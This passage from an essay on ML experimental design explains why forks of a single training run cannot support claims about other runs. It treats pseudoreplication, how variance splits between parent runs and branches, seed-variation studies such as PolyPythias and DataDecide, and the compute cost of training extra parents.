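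A claim about a kind of network also needs a stated scope, which might be only new seeds of the same training program or might include other datasets and larger models. More forks of the original run can't support extending a result to any of these, because they only provide more data about that run.

### Repeated measurements of one individual

Biologists call it pseudoreplication to treat repeated measurements of one individual as if they came from different individuals. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* describes an experiment in which a researcher counts the synapses on 100 brain cells from one treated rat and 100 from one untreated rat. A standard test that treats these as 200 independent measurements may find a clear effect. But any two rats differ, and the experiment can't separate that difference from the effect of the treatment.

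Forks avoid part of this problem because both branches share a parent, so much of what is peculiar to that parent cancels out when they are compared. But the effect may vary from parent to parent. Making twelve fork pairs from one run is like giving the same two treatments to one mouse repeatedly. According to *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, repeated measurements of one mouse resemble each other partly because they share the mouse's genes, age and environment. Treating them as independent can produce too many false positives if the researcher wants to draw conclusions beyond that mouse.

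This mistake, called pseudoreplication, is common in animal research. Some experiments treat pregnant mothers and measure their offspring. *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?* explains that each mother counts as one unit, however many pups she has, because the treatment reaches the whole litter at once and the pups affect each other in the womb. *What is the optimum design for my animal experiment?* cites a survey of studies that applied treatments at one level, such as parents, and measured effects at another, such as offspring. Of these studies, 22 per cent had genuine replication and 50 per cent had pseudoreplication.

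### How many parents, and how many forks of each?

Suppose a researcher trains m parent runs, makes n fork pairs from each, and averages all the effects. The uncertainty in this average has two sources. Parent variance measures how much the true effect differs from one parent to another, and branch variance measures how much fork pairs from the same parent differ. If the parents are independent, then

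variance of the average effect = parent variance / m + branch variance / (mn).

Making more forks from the same parent reduces only the part of the error that comes from variation between fork pairs. Suppose the effect has a standard deviation of 3 points between parents and 1 point between fork pairs from the same parent. The variances are 9 and 1, so the standard error with one fork pair from one parent is the square root of 10, or about 3.2 points.

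| Parents | Fork pairs from each | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | √(9/1 + 1/12) | 3.0 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | √(9/1 + 1/1,000) | 3.0 points |
| 6 | 2 | √(9/6 + 1/12) | 1.3 points |
| 12 | 1 | √(9/12 + 1/12) | 0.9 points |

The experiment with one parent can look far more precise than it is. Its twelve effects have a standard deviation of about 1 point, which gives a standard error of 1/√12, or 0.3 points. That figure is correct for a claim about this run, but about ten times too small for a claim about other runs. The researcher can't detect the problem from the data, because one parent gives no information about how much parents differ.

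The direction of the effect can also be wrong. If the average effect across parents is 2 points and the individual effects follow a bell curve, the change has the opposite effect in about a quarter of parents. Running more forks from one of those parents would make a researcher more confident of the wrong answer.

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes the same problem in tests of learning methods. If researchers tune a method's settings once and reuse them in every repeat, the results become correlated, so more repeats may hardly reduce the uncertainty.

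*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which tests whether memory helps programs that learn in small simulated mazes, uses a variance formula of the same form, with terms for training seeds, maps and evaluation noise. Differences in difficulty between maps add to the variance only when the claim is about new maps. They cancel out when every program is tested on the same maps and the claim is about those maps alone.

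Branches from the same parent run can vary more than the parent runs themselves. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) analyses 125 fine-tuned versions of MultiBERT. The pretraining run accounted for 38 per cent of the variance in scores on two tasks and 13 per cent on a third, so the randomness of fine-tuning mattered more. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tuning runs from one model with 35 billion weights scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 when only the seed changed. By contrast, the refusal profiles that Chang and colleagues compared depended much more on the pretraining run than on the randomness of later training on all 25 datasets they tested.

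These figures describe variation in the models' scores or behaviour. The formula uses the variation in an effect, which may be smaller or larger.

### One intervention at 114 checkpoints

Truong measured how much miniature transformers varied in their response to the 200-step pulse of weight decay. Truong first developed the method on five pairs of runs, then trained ten new pairs to test it. The two runs in a pair had different ordinary levels of weight decay but the same starting weights and batches, so Truong counted each pair as one independent unit, called a seed block.

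A rule fixed before these new runs selected 114 checkpoints in six groups. The checkpoints in a group had roughly the same training loss and overall size of weights, and all came from different runs. Truong made three fork pairs from each checkpoint and calculated

repeatability = checkpoint variance / (checkpoint variance + branch variance).

After 500 steps, the checkpoint variance was 0.1334 and the branch variance 0.00945, which gives a repeatability of 0.934 (95 per cent interval 0.894 to 0.967). The effect is a difference in the base-10 logarithm of the loss, so one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 in loss between checkpoints and about 1.25 between repeats from the same checkpoint.

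The repeatability of 0.934 is high because repeated forks of the same checkpoint responded similarly, while different checkpoints responded very differently. The calculation removed each run's average response, so it leaves out any tendency of a whole run to respond strongly or weakly. A researcher who made many forks from one of these checkpoints would know its response accurately but still know little about a similar-looking checkpoint in another run.

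Repeatability fell to 0.59 at 1,000 steps and 0.53 at 2,000. Responses kept diverging between checkpoints, but variation among branches from the same checkpoint grew much faster. At 500 steps the checkpoint variance was 14 times the branch variance, so extra forks from the same checkpoint would hardly improve an estimate of the average effect. At 2,000 steps the two variances were nearly equal, and extra forks would help more.

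### Can internal measurements replace new forks?

If researchers could recognise the same training state in different runs, they could measure an effect in one run and apply the result to matching checkpoints in others. Truong tested this idea with fifteen measures of each checkpoint's weights, internal responses and gradients.

Within a run, the measures gave some information about how a checkpoint would respond to the pulse. Truong removed what loss and weight size could already predict, then tested whether checkpoints with unusual measures for their run also responded unusually. Predictions for held-out seed blocks correlated with the actual responses at 0.33 to 0.46.

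The second test paired each checkpoint with one from an independently trained run that seemed likely to respond in the same way. Matching on the fifteen measures as well as loss and weight size made the paired responses 16.1 per cent closer. Truong then repeated the matching 100 times with placebos, made by scrambling the part of the measures that loss and weight size could not predict. The median improvement was still 12.9 per cent, and 30 of the 100 placebos did at least as well as the real measures. Much of the apparent gain therefore probably came from information that loss and weight size already contained.

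One possible explanation is that a measure can track changes in sensitivity within a run, but the same reading corresponds to different sensitivities in different runs. A researcher would then have to calibrate the measure for each run, which requires forks of that run.

The negative result does not rule out a weaker but useful relationship. Truong added an artificial signal to the measures, and the test detected it reliably only when it was nearly eight times as strong as the corresponding signal in the real measures. The positive result within runs also needs an independent test, because it came from a dataset that included the runs Truong had used to design the analysis. Both results concern one tiny network, one task and one kind of intervention.

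### Short forks and long horizons

Truong's results were most repeatable at 500 steps, but repeatability alone is not enough reason to prefer short horizons, because a highly repeatable effect may be temporary or much larger than the effect on the finished network.

*A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* attributes its fivefold overestimate to several features of forks. The branches inherit the peculiarities of one parent run, and a short measurement picks up temporary reactions to the change. The branches are identical until the fork, so they show the effect of making a change partway through training, which may differ from the effect of making it at the start.

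Forks from one run can still accurately predict what happens in other runs. One of the paper's experiments varied how far back the optimiser averages past gradients when training a language model with 124 million weights. Forks from a single run at step 700 predicted that lengthening the average lag from 30 to 42 steps would raise the loss near the end of training by 0.0071. The researchers then trained eight pairs of complete runs, with the longer lag in one run of each pair and the original lag in the other. The longer lag raised the loss by 0.0069, and the loss was higher in all eight pairs.

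The prediction failed when the rest of the training recipe changed. With a simpler version of the optimiser, also tested on eight seeds, the longer lag lowered the loss by 0.0014. Confirming the result on new seeds for one recipe could not show that it would hold for another.

A fork can also show a smaller effect than complete runs, and both results can be correct. The same paper compared high and low learning rates using an index of how long a memory of past gradients suited different parts of the update. The index differed by 0.169 between complete runs at the two rates, but by only 0.073 in eight pairs of branches forked at step 300. The branches started from the same state, so their difference came from the learning rate after the fork. The complete runs had trained at different rates from the beginning and reached different states by the time of the measurement.

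The right horizon therefore depends on the claim. To study what a network carries over from pretraining, for example, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis suggest intervening during the first one to five epochs of fine-tuning. To find out whether the effect persists, a researcher has to keep training the network after the intervention ends and measure again. For a claim about the finished network, the last measurement should come at the end of training.

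Choosing the main horizon in advance helps because a researcher who looks at many horizons and reports the most striking result will tend to exaggerate the effect. Truong chose 500 steps before training the confirmatory runs and reported 1,000 and 2,000 as secondary results. The choice of measure also matters. At 500 steps, most of Truong's networks got almost every answer wrong and some got nearly every answer right, so accuracy would have shown no effect in most pairs even where the loss had changed.

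### Which findings repeat across seeds?

Some groups have trained the same model many times and published the checkpoints. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more runs of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, to see how far its development depends on chance. Including the original runs, each size has ten runs with different starting weights and data orders, and each run has 154 checkpoints.

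Learning followed much the same general course in nearly all 50 runs. Performance began to improve at around step 1,000, and most of the improvement came before step 100,000. The team also used a statistical model to divide each run into stages based on changes in the weights. Runs with 160 million weights moved between stages at around steps 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000, with a standard deviation across seeds of at most 1,600 steps.

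The largest models were less consistent. Two of the ten runs with 410 million weights had loss spikes and ended much less accurate than the rest. Even among the other eight, the first change of stage came at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps. A researcher who had trained only one of the ten would have had a one-in-five chance of studying an outlier, and otherwise would have had no sign that outliers occurred.

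Individual answers varied more across seeds than overall performance did. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, models from different seeds reached about 0.7 on multiple-choice questions near step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5. The researchers suspect that agreement was high early on because all the models began by choosing the same wrong answers. A finding about when Pythia models start to answer science questions may therefore hold across seeds even if a finding about when they learn a particular answer does not.

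More seeds don't always help explain what the checkpoints show. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that early transitions between stages may be so consistent across seeds that researchers would have to intervene in training to tell whether they are connected with the formation of induction heads.

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the effects of training data repeat across runs in *DataDecide*. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, on each of 25 datasets with three seeds. Because they chose the dataset for each run, differences between the models are experimental evidence about the data, although each comparison changes the data for all of training.

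For some datasets, the standard deviation between billion-weight runs was as much as 2 percentage points on most tests, so a difference of 1 point between two single runs could easily be chance. Larger differences often carried over to other model sizes. Ranking the datasets using models with 150 million weights correctly predicted which of two datasets would produce the better billion-weight model about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. How well small models predicted large ones also depended on the test, and some tests were hard to predict at every size.

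The number of runs a researcher needs depends on the test. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion weights that differed only in their starting weights. On HellaSwag, a test with about 10,000 questions on how everyday situations continue, the standard deviation of the final scores was 0.12 points. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, it was 1.75 points, with an average score of only 11.9. A 2-point effect would be clear on HellaSwag with very few runs, but could easily be chance on HumanEval.

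Madaan and colleagues found that chance affected their results less when they measured the probability a model gave to an answer instead of whether it answered correctly. Measuring probability gets more information from each run, but forks of a single parent run are still evidence from only one parent.

### The cost of another parent

Madaan and colleagues did ten training runs, each with 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds on 256 A100 GPUs. Each run took about 15,300 GPU-hours, and all ten took about 153,000. Training two branches from an existing run for 500 steps each would take only about 300 GPU-hours.

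Each new parent has to train as far as the fork, so repeating a late fork in new runs takes much more compute than adding forks to an existing run. Suppose a researcher forks at step 45,000 and measures the effect 500 steps later. One parent with 12 fork pairs requires 57,000 training steps, while six parents with two pairs each require 282,000. With the standard deviations in the invented example, the second design reduces the standard error from 3.0 to 1.3 points but takes about five times as many steps.

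For a fixed budget, the most efficient number of fork pairs per parent is roughly

n = (branch standard deviation / parent standard deviation) × √(cost of a parent / cost of a fork pair).

In this example, training a parent takes as much compute as 45 fork pairs, so the best number of pairs per parent, n, is ⅓ × √45, or about 2. Even then, training another parent is better than making a third or fourth pair from each. If the fork comes at step 5,000 instead, a parent takes only as much compute as five pairs, and one pair per parent is best.

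*Learned, Then Lost* (2026), a study of the effect of a single training example, used eight seeds as separate parents and ran four conditions for each, making 32 runs. Fingerprints confirmed that the four runs from each seed had identical weights at step 199, just before the intervention, and that weights differed between seeds. Each run lasted 9,536 steps, so runs from the same seed shared only about the first 2 per cent of training.

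Many pretraining studies use only one run for each setting. *SPICE* (2026), which tests a way of spreading training across many machines, cites the cost of repeated runs and uses its computing budget to tune the settings instead. The ten experiments that Bordt and Pawelczyk combined all share one parent run, so anything unusual about that run could affect every result.

Forks made late in training cannot show how much complete runs vary. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a model with 1.6 billion weights, 90 per cent of the way through training, and continued it on three different sets of data. The average scores of the three resulting models had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, which the paper offers as a guide to the variance of its experiments. But the models shared the first 90 per cent of their training, so their agreement shows only that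 the last tenth added little variation to the average score. Complete runs might differ more.

A fork at the very beginning comes much closer to a new run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained groups of five models with 300 million weights each. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order changed, and 0.0072 when only the data order changed. These figures are too close to tell apart with five runs per group, so sharing the starting weights did little to make the final losses more alike. However, forking at step 0 saves no computing time.

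### Who can run the forks?

Outside researchers also need the right files to fork a run. Van der Wal and colleagues published their checkpoints and the shuffled data for each seed, so others can give a branch the same batches in the same order. Researchers can fork OLMo 2 and Open-1B with the optimiser state and original data order, but Pythia's original public checkpoints lack the optimiser state.

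Developers of the leading commercial models generally publish neither intermediate checkpoints nor the training data. Outsiders can prompt the finished model, and train it further if its weights are public, but they can't rewind its pretraining to test which documents produced a behaviour, whether those documents had to come early, or whether one internal structure helped another to form. They can study these questions on smaller open models, but they have to assume that the results carry over to a different dataset, design and size.

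A developer with all the files may still have only one full-sized run. Forks of that run can show why this model acquired a behaviour, which may be what the developer needs to know before releasing it, but they can't show what usually happens when a company trains such a model.
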